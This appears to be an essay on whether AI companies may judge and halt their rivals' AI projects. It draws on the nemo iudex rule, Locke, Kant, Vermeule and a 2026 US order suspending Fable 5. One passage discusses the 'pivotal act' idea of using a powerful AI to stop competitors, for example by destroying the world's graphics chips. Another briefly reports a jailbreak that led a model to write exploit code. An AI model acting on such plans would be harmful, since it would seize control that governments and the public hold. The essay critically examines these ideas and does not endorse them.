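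The public also has an interest in avoiding a catastrophe, and the companies may give it too little weight because most of the victims would be neither their owners nor their customers. Four firms could therefore agree on a pace that was still too fast. Two days before the subscribers sued, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute called the risks from advanced AI catastrophic and "plausibly existential" in a letter to the Senate's leaders, published by ARI (2026). The coalition asked Congress to let the government, rather than the companies, set binding standards. Many people probably want both better products for their subscription and a lower chance of disaster, and four sellers have no particular claim to decide for them how much of one to give up for the other.

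## Judging one's own cause when no impartial judge exists

The fourth premise of the argument against AI firms is that no exception to the *nemo iudex* rule applies. The most promising exception is the rule of necessity, which covers cases where every available judge has the same interest. A firm that wanted to stop a rival could invoke it by arguing that nobody is impartial because everyone has a stake in human survival. It could also argue that no public body can act in time.

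### Judges who ruled on their own pay

*The Rule of Necessity* (Bayer, 2007) quotes a federal appeals court's 1976 summary of the exception: "where all are disqualified, none are disqualified". The best-known application of the exception is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Will* (1980). Federal judges' salaries normally rose each October along with those of other officials, but for four years in a row, starting in 1976, Congress passed laws to cancel or reduce the increase. Thirteen district judges sued, relying on a clause of the Constitution that forbids Congress to cut judges' pay while they are in office.

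The trial court gave the case to a judge who had joined the bench too recently to belong to the group that first sued. But the dispute soon covered later years, and by then every federal judge stood to gain from it, including the justices of the Supreme Court. Both sides agreed that the justices should decide anyway. Chief Justice Burger still examined the question, and traced the rule of necessity to 1430, when an English court let the Chancellor of Oxford judge a case to which he was a party because nobody could appoint a substitute. Burger reasoned that the statute on disqualification rests on the assumption that another judge will take over, and that if nobody can, disqualification leaves the parties without a court.

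The justices ruled for the judges on two of the four years. In 1976 and 1979, the pay rise had already taken effect when the President signed the law blocking it, so the law unconstitutionally cut the judges' pay. In 1977 and 1978, Congress blocked the rise before it took effect, once by only a day.

The exception is narrow. Burger considered whether the case could go to another district judge or to a specially assembled appeals court, and accepted the justices' interest only because every substitute shared it. A substitute must also have the power to settle the question. In a later dispute about judges' pay, the Department of Justice's *Reply Brief for the United States* argued that the justices had to sit because only they could reconsider a 1920 precedent of the Court. An AI firm could use this point, since an agency without the power to stop a project is not an available judge of whether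 the project should stop.

The rule of necessity only removes an objection to a judge who already has authority. In the judges' pay case, Burger confirmed that the Court had jurisdiction before he asked whether its members were disqualified. An AI firm has no jurisdiction over its competitors, and even a perfect analogy with that case would not give it any.

### Does a threat to everyone disqualify everyone?

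If a rival's project might kill everybody, then everyone who could decide whether to stop it has an enormous interest in the decision. If that interest disqualified them all, the rule of necessity would allow any of them to decide, and the AI firm would be as qualified to judge as anyone else.

The firm has a commercial interest that the rest of the public does not share. An interest that the whole public shares does not disqualify anyone. Even if it did, the rule of necessity would excuse only that shared interest, not the firm's commercial one. In the Alabama insurance case, likewise, only the justice with his own lawsuit had to withdraw. If one of the justices in *Will* had also owned a company that would collect a fee if the judges won, that justice would have had to leave the case to the others.

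A firm might reply that hardly anyone is free of commercial interests in AI. An official's pension fund may own Alphabet shares, and a judge may use a rival's chatbot. But these interests are small or remote, and officials can sell shares or pass a case to a colleague. A competitor cannot stop being a competitor for an afternoon. (Whether such a firm's expertise makes up for its interest is a separate argument.)

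### Locke, Hobbes and Kant on private judgment

Judges in *Will* could take the existence of courts for granted. John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) asks what people may do in a state of nature, where there are no courts. Locke thought that a moral law still forbids them to harm one another. Because there are no officials to enforce this law, he thought everyone may enforce it, including people whom the offender has not hurt (sections 7 to 11). He admitted that this would seem strange, but pointed out that a king needs some such right to punish a foreigner, who never agreed to the king's laws.

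Locke accepted that people may be judges in their own cause if they have no common judge. He allowed them only as much punishment as reparation and restraint require, but expected them to go further. In section 125 of the Second Treatise, he wrote that passion and revenge carry people too far in their own cases, while lack of concern makes them careless in other people's. The lack of "a known and indifferent judge" was one of the main reasons he gave for creating a government.

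The lack of an impartial judge is a real exception to the *nemo iudex* rule, but it doesn't cover two American AI firms, because they share courts and a legislature, even if Congress has not yet decided what to do about dangerous training runs. Locke's right of enforcement also applies only against someone who has broken the moral law. A rival that honestly and reasonably believed its project was safe would not obviously have broken it, though one that knowingly gambled with other people's lives might have.

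In chapter 15 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes says that people in a dispute should submit to an arbitrator, and that nobody is a fit arbitrator in his own cause. But he thought people must always want such rules to be followed, and must act on them only when it is safe to do so. Someone who kept the rules while nobody else did would make himself "a prey to others". On this view, a firm need not wait for a reckless competitor to destroy it, but it must sincerely want an arbitrator and accept one as soon as its competitor will.

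Immanuel Kant's argument applies even to a firm with no selfish motive, a case in which both earlier arguments might seem to lose their force. In section 44 of the *Doctrine of Right* (1797), he argued that even good and law-abiding people are insecure without a public authority, because each has a right to do what seems right and good to them. They can disagree without anyone being greedy, and no one's opinion binds the others. Kant's objection would apply to an AI firm that gave away all its profits and to a charity that wanted to stop a project, so it covers more cases than the *nemo iudex* rule.

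Kant did allow people to force others out of this lawless condition, but he meant forcing them to join a common legal order. If a firm did this to its rivals, the judges of that order could rule against the firm as well. His view would therefore support pressing a competitor to accept a regulator, but not wrecking its computers on the basis of the firm's own verdict.

### Self-defence

The law lets people act on their own judgment when somebody attacks them. In section 19 of the Second Treatise, Locke argues that a man may kill a thief who attacks him for his coat, because the law can't arrive in time and nothing can repair the loss of his life. The victim of a past theft may only go to law, even if he lost everything. Locke adds in section 20 that both sides must return to the courts once an attack is over. An AI firm that feared human extinction could use the same reasoning, since nobody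 could repair that either.

Profiting from stopping a rival would not defeat a firm's claim of self-defence. A nephew who kills a rich uncle in self-defence can generally still inherit from him. Likewise, if stopping the rival really were self-defence, the firm's commercial gain would make people suspicious but would not make the act wrong, so the fourth premise would fail.

But the law allows self-defence only under strict conditions. The threat must normally be imminent, the force must be necessary and proportionate, and the defender may have to justify it afterwards to a prosecutor or jury. Governments have used a similar standard since 1837, when British forces crossed into the United States and burned the *Caroline*, a steamer supplying Canadian rebels. The American Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, demanded that Britain show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming,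 leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

Proportion is probably the easiest condition for the firm to meet. Ruining one training run costs a competitor money and may hurt nobody, which is a small harm compared with a catastrophe. Imminence is much harder to show, because a training run can last for months and the resulting system may do no harm until someone releases it or it escapes.

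The firm could answer that its last chance to prevent the harm may come long before the harm itself. If a kidnapper plans to kill a captive on Friday and the captive can escape only on Tuesday, few people would tell the captive to wait. But the captive knows what the kidnapper intends and can't call the police, whereas an AI firm usually has a disputed estimate of a danger that its rival does not intend, and it can call a regulator. Suppose a man believes there is a 1% chance that explosives in his neighbour's shed will destroy the street. Even though that risk is intolerable, he should call the fire department and may not burn the shed down himself.

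If the fire department refused to come, a person might be justified in entering someone else's building to put out a burning fuse. An AI firm could conceivably be in that position. It would have to act openly enough for a court to judge its actions later, which covert sabotage is designed to prevent.

### The dispute over pivotal acts

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that humanity's position is much closer to the case of the burning fuse. In a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, he wrote that chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so several other developers will be able to destroy the world within about two years of the first. On his account, the first developer's restraint would therefore achieve nothing. Somebody would have to use a powerful AI to stop the others while very few projects are that advanced, which he calls a "pivotal act".

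Yudkowsky also argued that no weaker action would be enough. He said that an AI too weak to be dangerous could not stop someone else from building a dangerous one a year later, and that nobody had been able to name a counterexample. To illustrate the power required, he described an AI that destroys all the world's graphics processors, the chips that train AI. He was not proposing this as a plan. He deliberately chose a frightening example because he thought vague proposals only sound gentler than they are.

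Andrew Critch, another researcher who takes extinction seriously, replied earlier that year to people who held such views. He objected to AI companies planning to forcibly shut down everyone else, even without violence. He argued that such a plan does damage long before anyone carries it out, because it frightens other laboratories and governments and makes them race or prepare to defend themselves. Critch thought a company would probably develop other surprising abilities before it could perform a pivotal act, and could demonstrate them to neutral and influential outsiders, who could then help regulate AI. He was willing to consider emergency equipment for disabling computers running an out-of-control AI, but he did not want AI developers to plan it.

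Critch's plan would bring in the impartial judge that Locke wanted, but several commenters doubted that the judge would ever act. One pointed out that governments had not banned gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, even though its risk is far easier to understand than AI's and no great industry depends on the research. Another thought that a unilateral act was preferable despite all the hostility it would cause, because it was so much more likely to happen than a joint one. Yudkowsky asked who would control Critch's emergency equipment, and what would happen to countries that refused to let anyone monitor their computers. International enforcement also needs force, and describing it without mentioning that force makes enforcement look too easy.

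These replies show that a public solution may fail, but not that a private one would succeed. A sceptical commenter asked what the company would do after it destroyed the chips. Governments would treat it as an enemy, and countries would rebuild the factories. To prevent that, the company would need to be able to defeat or manipulate every government on earth, which would make it a world government itself.

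In section 13 of the Second Treatise, Locke granted that government is the proper remedy for the problems that arise when people judge their own cases. But he added that "absolute monarchs are but men", and that a ruler who commands a multitude and answers to nobody is also a judge in his own cause. Likewise, a company that performed a pivotal act might end the danger from other AI projects, but nobody could hold it to account the way a court can hold someone who pleads self-defence.

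A commenter who did not want anyone to found a company for this purpose offered a more careful defence. Suppose a well-meaning team simply finds that it has an AI able to stop all the others. According to the commenter, this would be evidence that rivals are close behind and that regulation has failed, and the team should then compare the risk that its own AI is unsafe with the risk of waiting. The commenter asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to be systematically biased in that comparison.

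The *nemo iudex* rule assumes that an impartial judge exists. Without one, a team deciding whether to use its AI to stop rivals' projects would have to judge both its own AI and those projects, and it has a stake in both answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that using the AI carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and waiting carries a 5% risk. If the team halves the first figure, out of pride in its work, and doubles the second, it will put the risk of acting at 5% and the risk of waiting at 10%. It will then act, which doubles the real risk. The team need not be greedy to make these mistakes, but a commercial interest would push it towards both.

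The danger grows if every capable firm has the same permission, as Hobbes thought fairness required. If each of five firms has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it must act, the chance that at least one does is about 41%. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. One mistaken firm is enough for a pivotal act, whereas a joint decision would require several firms to make the same mistake.

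A further comment compared the problem to safety at a nuclear power station. Armed police could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room, but nobody designs a reactor to depend on that, and most of its safety comes from many layers of ordinary precautions. The comparison allows for a desperate act in a real emergency, but it gives companies a strong reason not to plan on one. Yudkowsky himself called in 2023 for governments to impose an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs.

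### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Whether the exception applies to AI firms now depends on whether anyone else can stop a dangerous project. In June 2026 the US government showed that it could cut off public access to a model in about a day.

In the week Fable 5 came out, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and told Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, happened to mention the jailbreak on Thursday during a call with White House officials about something else. They sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. On Friday 12 June the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models.

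The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone by 10pm. The order was the government's most significant step so far to restrict advanced models, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

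The government's procedure was poor. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, told Herrera and Nolan that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress had not designed export controls for publicly available AI systems.

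The evidence of danger also looks weak, although most of what is public comes from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers got the model to find several software flaws and to write code exploiting one of them. Anthropic then tried eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, and all of them could write the same exploit. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were back the next day.

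In this case, Amazon complained and officials decided. Amazon's interests were mixed, because it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and could lose money from a ban. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about every company's frontier models. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* reports that executives of other technology firms gave warnings too. If any of those firms competed with Anthropic, they were still only asking officials to act, which the *nemo iudex* rule allows.

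### OpenAI on who should decide

Nine days before the order, OpenAI published *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), which proposed a national framework based on state safety laws and a stronger federal testing body. MLex (2026) quotes the blueprint as saying that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately determine the rules, and that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group".

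That week, on 4 June, Anthropic instead proposed that the leading developers create a coordinated way to slow down or pause, with checks that would let each confirm that its rivals had stopped, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*. But the two companies agreed that governments should be able to stop dangerous AI. Even while protesting against the June order, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair statutory process.

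These statements count against any claim by either company that it had to judge a competitor because nobody else should. Sam Altman was more direct in a speech quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Governments Must Lead on AI Governance*. He told political leaders not to cede their responsibilities "to AI labs like mine", and said technologists had special knowledge about AI but no "special wisdom about humanity".

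OpenAI has a commercial interest in its position. It is losing customers to Anthropic, which gives it a reason to say that no single laboratory should set the pace, and one national framework could be easier to comply with than many state laws. But OpenAI later called for mandatory national regulation, which would bind OpenAI as well. The statement explains who ought to decide, but not what an AI firm should do if those decision-makers don't act, which is the question a firm raises when it invokes necessity.

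### Is the government impartial?

The US government had been fighting Anthropic for months when it issued the June order. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the administration had responded by labelling it a supply-chain risk. In *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, Transformer found it hard to tell whether officials had acted out of concern for safety or to crush a company they disliked. An unnamed official in Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, blamed the order on Anthropic's reaction to the government's concerns. This explanation suggests that the order was partly about Anthropic's attitude, though a regulator may reasonably care how a company responds to a warning.

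Some evidence suggests that the administration's motive was not simple favouritism. The National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. The administration also later limited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for 12 days, until 8 July, compared with about 19 days offline for Fable 5. Anthropic received an order and OpenAI a request, so the treatment was not equal, but it was more even than one would expect from simple favouritism.

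The secrecy that followed is a more lasting problem. The administration finished a framework for reviewing new models in August but had still not published it by October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. Conner had warned in the Center for American Progress article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that a president could secretly hold back one company's model while approving that of a competitor, perhaps one in which his family had invested. The think tank opposes the administration, and the article presents this only as a possibility. Even so, an official with such an investment would have the same kind of interest as an AI firm, and outsiders could not easily discover it.

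Companies can also influence the judge. In May, the White House cancelled the signing of an executive order on AI a few hours before the ceremony, reportedly because of phone calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders, according to Lawfare. The version the President signed on 2 June gave the government less time to examine a new model than the 90 days in the draft. According to Just Security, the administration generally relies on broad executive discretion and alliances with "self-interested private sector elites".

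A government's bias does not make an AI firm the right judge. Another official can replace a biased one, and a court can review a biased agency's decision. Anthropic had gone to court over the supply-chain label. Locke allowed people to defend themselves where judges openly pervert the law, but a government that examines a complaint and rejects it has not openly perverted the law. Even if every official were biased, the rule of necessity would still leave the decision to the body that already had legal authority, which a competitor lacks.

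### Slow governments and distant rivals

The June order shows that officials can act within a day, but not that they can act competently. They may act quickly because they have not stopped to investigate. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complained in remarks quoted by PYMNTS that the government had done no preparatory work and had not hired the experts it needed, and he called the result "almost vibes-based".

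The order also concerned the use of two finished models. A firm that feared a competitor's training run would need someone with the power to stop the training, and it is doubtful that export controls would give anyone that power. Congress could grant it, but that autumn it was only discussing bills. An AI firm could therefore argue that no available judge had clear authority over the project it feared. This is its best argument for necessity, but it is weaker if the firm has lobbied against giving anyone such authority. The firm would also have to try existing bodies, since officials who stretched export law in June might stretch another law.

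Foreign rivals are harder to stop because Washington can't order a laboratory in Beijing to stop training. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that restrictions on American models might hand Chinese developers a victory. That worry has some support. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could also write the exploit that had led the government to take Fable 5 away from its users.

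Locke thought independent rulers remain in a state of nature with one another, and this is roughly true for AI in 2026. OpenAI has said an international organisation should be able to slow frontier development when necessary. In July, Altman proposed an American-led forum that would provide "expert and impartial analysis" of AI's risks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Neither body exists, and China might not regard an American-led one as impartial.

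The lack of a world judge gives more freedom to governments than to companies. An American firm that sabotaged a Chinese laboratory would be making its country's foreign policy, and the Chinese government might retaliate against people who had no part in the decision. The American government can negotiate, threaten or restrict the supply of chips. The Chinese government can order its own developers to stop, and it has as much reason as anyone to avoid extinction.

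Once a developer has published a model's weights, a judge may have nothing left to halt. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls then work only at certain chokepoints. Thorlin (2026) adds in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that the Court's decisions have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating such models. A competitor could stop people from running the copies only by controlling a large part of the world's computers, which would be a pivotal act.

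## Vermeule's case against the rule

The argument against AI firms depends on the *nemo iudex* rule, which Adrian Vermeule, a law professor at Harvard, thinks is unsound. He calls it "an exaggerated and misleading half-truth" because American public law routinely departs from it. Many state legislators draw the boundaries of their own districts, agencies decide cases that they brought themselves, and federal judges rule on their own pay. If he is right, the fact that a firm would profit from halting a rival's AI development does not by itself show that the firm may not order the halt.

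### When any decider would have a stake

Some violations of the rule are unavoidable, because someone has to settle how far an institution's power extends. *Martin v. Hunter's Lessee* (1816) was about whether the U.S. Supreme Court could overturn state courts' decisions on federal law. State officials worried that federal judges would stretch federal power, including their own. Justice Joseph Story replied that the power to make the final decision "must rest somewhere" and that anyone who held it might abuse it. Whether federal or state courts had the last word on jurisdiction, they would be judging the extent of their own power. Vermeule points out that both arrangements therefore break the rule, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

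His second example is judicial review, the power of courts to strike down unconstitutional laws. Its defenders often say that without it Congress would judge the validity of its own laws. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron replied that a court with the last word also rules on whether its own view is acceptable, and Vermeule agrees. He thinks that letting Congress and the Court each follow its own reading of the Constitution only "puts several foxes in charge of several henhouses", since each would still be judging its own cause.

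These examples don't help an AI firm much. They are about the limits of the decider's own power, whereas a decision to halt a rival's project is about the danger of that project. Somebody must make the final decision on that too, but it can be somebody who gains nothing from the outcome.

Vermeule also describes cases where a neutral body is possible but politicians have reasons to undermine it. In 2011 Arizona's governor and state senate removed the chair of the state's independent districting commission, whom the governor accused of favouring Democrats. Politicians could treat an AI regulator the same way, though they might not succeed. Arizona's supreme court reinstated the chair within weeks.

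### Expertise, independence and energy

Even where a neutral decider is available, using one can cost more than it is worth. Vermeule discusses three main costs besides money.

The first is expertise. The federal Administrative Procedure Act makes agencies use different staff to prosecute cases and to judge them, but it exempts agency heads, who can order an investigation and later decide the resulting case, in which the agency is a party. Vermeule thinks courts accept this mainly because agencies need expertise. Supporters of the arrangement in the 1930s argued that an agency could not develop that expertise unless it both chose which cases to bring and decided them.

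The second is independence, and his example is the pay of members of Congress. At the Constitutional Convention of 1787, Madison thought it would be indecent for legislators to "put their hands into the public purse". But if the states paid them, the states could control them. Alexander Hamilton warned that "those who pay are the masters of those who are paid". Madison suggested tying their pay to the price of wheat or some other commodity, but most delegates thought a fixed standard would be unpopular or unsuited to changing conditions. They let Congress set its own pay by statute, which the President can veto. Roger Sherman worried that members would pay themselves too little.

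Third, the rule can reduce what Hamilton called energy, an institution's capacity and motivation to act. Edmund Randolph wanted to keep the President from pardoning treason, since the President might be guilty of it himself or might have used the traitors. The Convention refused. Hamilton later defended its decision, arguing that a well-timed pardon might end a rebellion, while Congress would take too long to assemble. "The loss of a week, a day, an hour, may sometimes be fatal," he wrote. In other cases self-interest is the source of energy, because people with a stake in a problem have more reason to act on it. Vermeule calls it a fallacy to assume that what they do will be bad for everyone else.

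Vermeule concludes that impartiality is one good among several, which the designers of an institution should balance against the others. He does not claim that interested people should usually decide, or that bias is harmless. But a critic who has found a conflict of interest must still show that it is avoidable and that avoiding it would be better overall. Vermeule even denies that *nemo iudex* is a presumption with exceptions. He compares a principle with so many exceptions to a house made mostly of doors, and contrasts it with the rule against killing, which he does consider a presumption because its exceptions, such as self-defence, are few and well defined.

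Designers can also let the interested party decide but limit the damage it can do. At Madison's suggestion, the Convention required a two-thirds vote for either house of Congress to expel a member, so that a bare majority could not throw out its opponents. James Wilson said that if a President pardoned his own accomplices in treason, Congress could still impeach him.

### Replies to Vermeule

Vermeule later made the same argument in a book, *The Constitution of Risk*. Turley (2015), in *A Fox in the Hedges*, complained that the book tells people to balance risks without saying how to weigh them. Many of the risks have no common measure, and Turley feared that neutral-sounding talk of risk could hide the preferences of whoever does the balancing. He was writing about constitutional theory in general and mentioned the *nemo iudex* argument only in a footnote, but his complaint applies well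 to that argument. Vermeule had already conceded that designers balance "with ill-specified weights, under conditions of grave uncertainty", and answered that they must choose some rule anyway.

That is a fair answer for a constitutional convention but would be a poor one for an AI firm, because the less certain the weights are, the more easily the firm could choose ones that favoured a halt.

Turley also objects that something is lost when values are turned into risks. For the *nemo iudex* rule, that would be the idea that the affected person has a claim to a neutral judge. Vermeule quotes Hobbes's argument from fairness but then treats impartiality mostly as a quality that an institution can have more or less of. If a competitor stops a developer's project, the developer has a complaint even if the competitor was, on balance, the most useful judge.

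A different reply concerns President Trump's firing of FBI director James Comey in May 2017, during an investigation into Trump's ties to Russia. Vermeule pointed out that an innocent president might also want to end an unwarranted investigation. Take Care's *Trump's Innocence and the Rule of Law* (2017) accepts this, but argues that firing an investigator to end an investigation is wrong even if the president is innocent, for the familiar reasons of error, corruption and lost trust. It admits that Vermeule's theory may allow him to agree. The same reasons apply to anyone who can end an inquiry or a project, whether or not that person is called a judge, so they support extending the rule to AI firms.

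Some of the practices on Vermeule's list may be bad. He mentions that judges rule on requests for their own disqualification, and that nobody can review a Supreme Court justice's ruling on such a request. Bam (2015), in *Our Unconstitutional Recusal Procedure*, argues that letting judges rule on their own disqualification violates due process because it makes them judges in their own cause. The Supreme Court published an ethics code in November 2023, but according to Lazarus (2026), in *Lessons from the States for Promoting Procedural Regularity in U.S. Supreme Court*, it still has no procedure for applying the code to particular cases. Lazarus considers the justices' stumbling response to recusal requests a major reason for the public's falling faith in the Court. The age of the practice does not show that it does more good than harm.

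People also read the same constitutional clauses in opposite ways. The Twenty-Seventh Amendment delays any change in Congress's pay until after an election. The Salt Lake Tribune's *No, Trump can't pardon himself. The Constitution tells us so* (2017) treats this delay as one sign of a broad principle against self-dealing, while Vermeule regards it as a tweak to a system in which legislators still set their own pay. In 1974 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel relied on the maxim to conclude that a president cannot pardon himself, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Vermeule, by contrast, repeats the argument that Richard Nixon could have done the country a service by pardoning himself, since Gerald Ford would then not have had to do it.

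The best reply is probably to narrow the rule so that it only bars people from judging particular disputes in which they have a direct and substantial financial stake. Most of Vermeule's examples involve legislators making general arrangements, or officials with no money at stake. An agency head who decides a case the agency brought, for instance, does not keep the fine. Among his examples of people judging particular disputes, only the judges' pay cases involve a direct financial stake, and those come under the rule of necessity. The narrower rule therefore has few exceptions, much like the rule against killing.

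Vermeule anticipates this argument and says that a narrow rule would not cover Bonham's Case itself. The College's share of the fines presumably went to its treasury rather than to the censors, just as fines that federal judges impose go to the government that pays their salaries. But responsibility for a village's income was enough to disqualify the mayor of Monroeville, and federal judges have no such responsibility for the government's income. The narrow rule can therefore cover the mayor, arguably the College's censors, and the chief executive of an AI firm, without covering every judge who imposes a fine.

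### Does the firm have to decide, or only inform?

A defender of AI firms could still claim that the three benefits are so large in their case that even the narrow rule should not apply. That claim depends partly on whether the public would lose each benefit if the firm only gave advice.

An AI firm can usually share what it knows about the danger, so the hard case is knowledge that people cannot put into words. Defenders of letting legislators draw districts say that legislators know their communities from experience and could not easily pass that knowledge on to a commission. An experienced engineer may also sense that a training run is going wrong without being able to explain why. But a regulator can hire the engineer, who would bring that experience to the new job and could sell any shares in the old firm.

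The firm also knows its own models much better than its rival's. The people who know most about the rival's project work for the rival, so if only expertise mattered, the rival should judge itself. The source of the firm's opinion matters too. In *Liteky v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court said that a judge who thinks badly of a defendant after hearing the evidence is not biased in the relevant sense. Courts are more suspicious of opinions a judge brings from outside the case, and a firm's opinion of its rival comes mostly from competing with it.

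Speed is a better reason to let the firm decide. Hamilton argued that the president should have the power to pardon treason because one person can act faster than an assembly. That argument applies equally to the head of a public agency, so speed favours the firm only in an emergency when no official can act in time.

Energy is also useful only when more action would be good. Someone who thinks governments will stop far too few AI projects may welcome a firm with a strong motive to stop them, but the same motive would lead the firm to stop harmless projects. The public can get most of the benefit from competitors' complaints. A competitor has a commercial reason to look for faults that a salaried inspector might miss, and it keeps that reason if somebody else decides what to do about them.

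The third possible benefit is freedom from political pressure. An official may be afraid of being fired for stopping a company that the president likes, whereas a firm does not face that risk. But a firm may need government contracts and permission to sell its models abroad, and the June order against Anthropic showed how quickly officials can take a firm's products off the market.

Vermeule's argument about independence would not justify giving a firm power over its rivals. Congress sets its own pay to avoid being controlled by the states, but it does not set state officials' pay. By analogy, an AI firm and its rival should each be free to run their own research and to stop their own training.

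If politicians are the problem, a court or an independent agency could decide. Vermeule is sceptical about such agencies, and cites evidence that presidents typically control agency policy by the end of a first term. This is a real weakness in the agency option, but a president's appointee does not normally gain customers when a developer has to stop.

### Could rival firms keep one another honest?

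Madison expected competing institutions to restrain one another, and wrote that ambition must "counteract ambition". Vermeule is unconvinced, because politicians may care more about their party or their own careers than about their institution. A defender of AI firms might hope that they would restrain one another if each could stop the others. AI executives probably have stronger reasons to defend their firms than politicians do to defend their institutions, but the firms' conflicts would not necessarily produce good decisions.

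Vermeule gives the example of local tennis tournaments that can't afford referees for the early rounds, so each player calls the balls that land on their own side. A player who cheats can expect the opponent to cheat back, which gives both a reason to be fair. But Vermeule thinks this arrangement is very fragile, because people misjudge close balls in their own favour, and near the end of the match the opponent has little time left to retaliate.

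This problem would be worse with AI firms, because a firm that expected to gain a decisive lead by stopping its closest rival would have little reason to fear what the rival did next. Fear of revenge could also prevent justified halts, since two firms with dangerous projects might each leave the other alone in return for the same favour.

### Authority, checks and duties

The officials in Vermeule's examples have legal authority for what they do. The Constitution lets Congress set its own pay and lets the President pardon traitors. Nobody has given Anthropic or OpenAI the power to stop the other's projects, and if Congress tried to grant it, the court decisions about competitors who regulate competitors would be an obstacle.

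Vermeule also addresses his argument to the people who design institutions. A firm that used the argument on its own behalf would have to weigh the value of its own knowledge and speed, and so would be judging whether it should be the judge. The delegates of 1787 faced a mild version of this problem. Benjamin Franklin warned them that several young men in the room would probably become senators, and that if the Convention recommended generous pay, people might accuse it of "having carved out places for ourselves". But the delegates could only propose a constitution, which the states then had to ratify.

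Other people can also check the officials afterwards. Voters can remove legislators who overpay themselves, and Congress can impeach a president who abuses the pardon power. When an AI firm stops a rival, the rival's customers have no vote at the firm. The firm's shareholders may have one, but they would profit from the halt.

Officials also owe duties to the people they govern. In *Fiduciary Constitutionalism*, Leib and Shugerman (2019) trace the President's oath to "faithfully execute" the office through centuries of English and American documents that used similar language to forbid self-dealing. They conclude that a pardon is invalid if the President grants it for personal benefit and not in the public interest. Courts may not accept that conclusion, but few people would deny that a president owes loyalty to the public. A company's directors owe loyalty mainly to the company and its shareholders,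 and that duty could give them a reason to stop a competitor. Anthropic's charter also commits it to the public benefit, but under the law of Delaware, where it is incorporated, only shareholders can sue to enforce that commitment.

Vermeule's argument therefore makes the first premise less absolute, but it does not give firms the authority to stop their rivals. Congress could reasonably accept some bias in return for knowledge or speed it could not get otherwise, and reciting the Latin maxim would not be enough to refute that choice. But Congress would have to weigh the bias against the benefits, and it could limit the power or take it back. A firm that stopped a rival on its own authority would be relying only on its own estimate of the benefits.

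## Arrangements that would satisfy the rule

A firm that is barred from deciding to halt a rival can still help bring about the halt. When a judge has a stake in a case, courts usually give the case to another judge. Sometimes they let a decision stand because a higher court can rehear the case in full, or because the parties knew about the stake and accepted it. An AI firm might also hope that stopping its own work first would qualify it to judge the work of others. Of these arrangements, only transferring the decision to another judge suits a halt well, and only if the new judge has no stake either.

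### Handing the decision to somebody else

William Saunders worked on safety at OpenAI for three years and later published principles for companies racing to build AGI. The first is that a company should seek the broadest and most legitimate authority it can for a high-risk decision, which includes involving people with no conflict of interest.

Involving other people achieves little if the interested person keeps the last word. Saunders recalled that under OpenAI's safety policy an advisory group could advise on whether a dangerous model was safe enough to release, but the chief executive could overrule it. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a stricter division of roles that American heart specialists use when they write treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to a company whose drug competes with one under discussion may join the discussion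 but may not vote on the affected recommendations. An AI firm with evidence against a competitor could reasonably have the same role.

The people who do vote need to be disinterested. In *Commonwealth Coatings v. Continental Casualty* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out an arbitration award because the supposedly neutral arbitrator had earned about $12,000 in consulting fees, over four or five years, from a company with a stake in the dispute. Nobody accused him of actual bias, but the losing side hadn't known about the fees.

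Several American proposals would have private organisations certify that AI developers are safe. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme with up to five such organisations. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay their certifiers, who would then have a financial reason to be lenient. The essay proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that whoever assesses the risk would lose money by approving a dangerous project. But an insurer's loss can't exceed its capital, so it might still give too little weight to a catastrophe that would bankrupt it.

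A certifier that depends on the developer is likely to stop too little. When a competitor wants the developer halted, a certifier that depends on the competitor is more worrying. Bak-Coleman found that the independence standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of AI testing groups, rules out control by the company under evaluation but does not expressly rule out control by its competitors. The standard only requires evaluators to disclose any shares a competitor holds in them.

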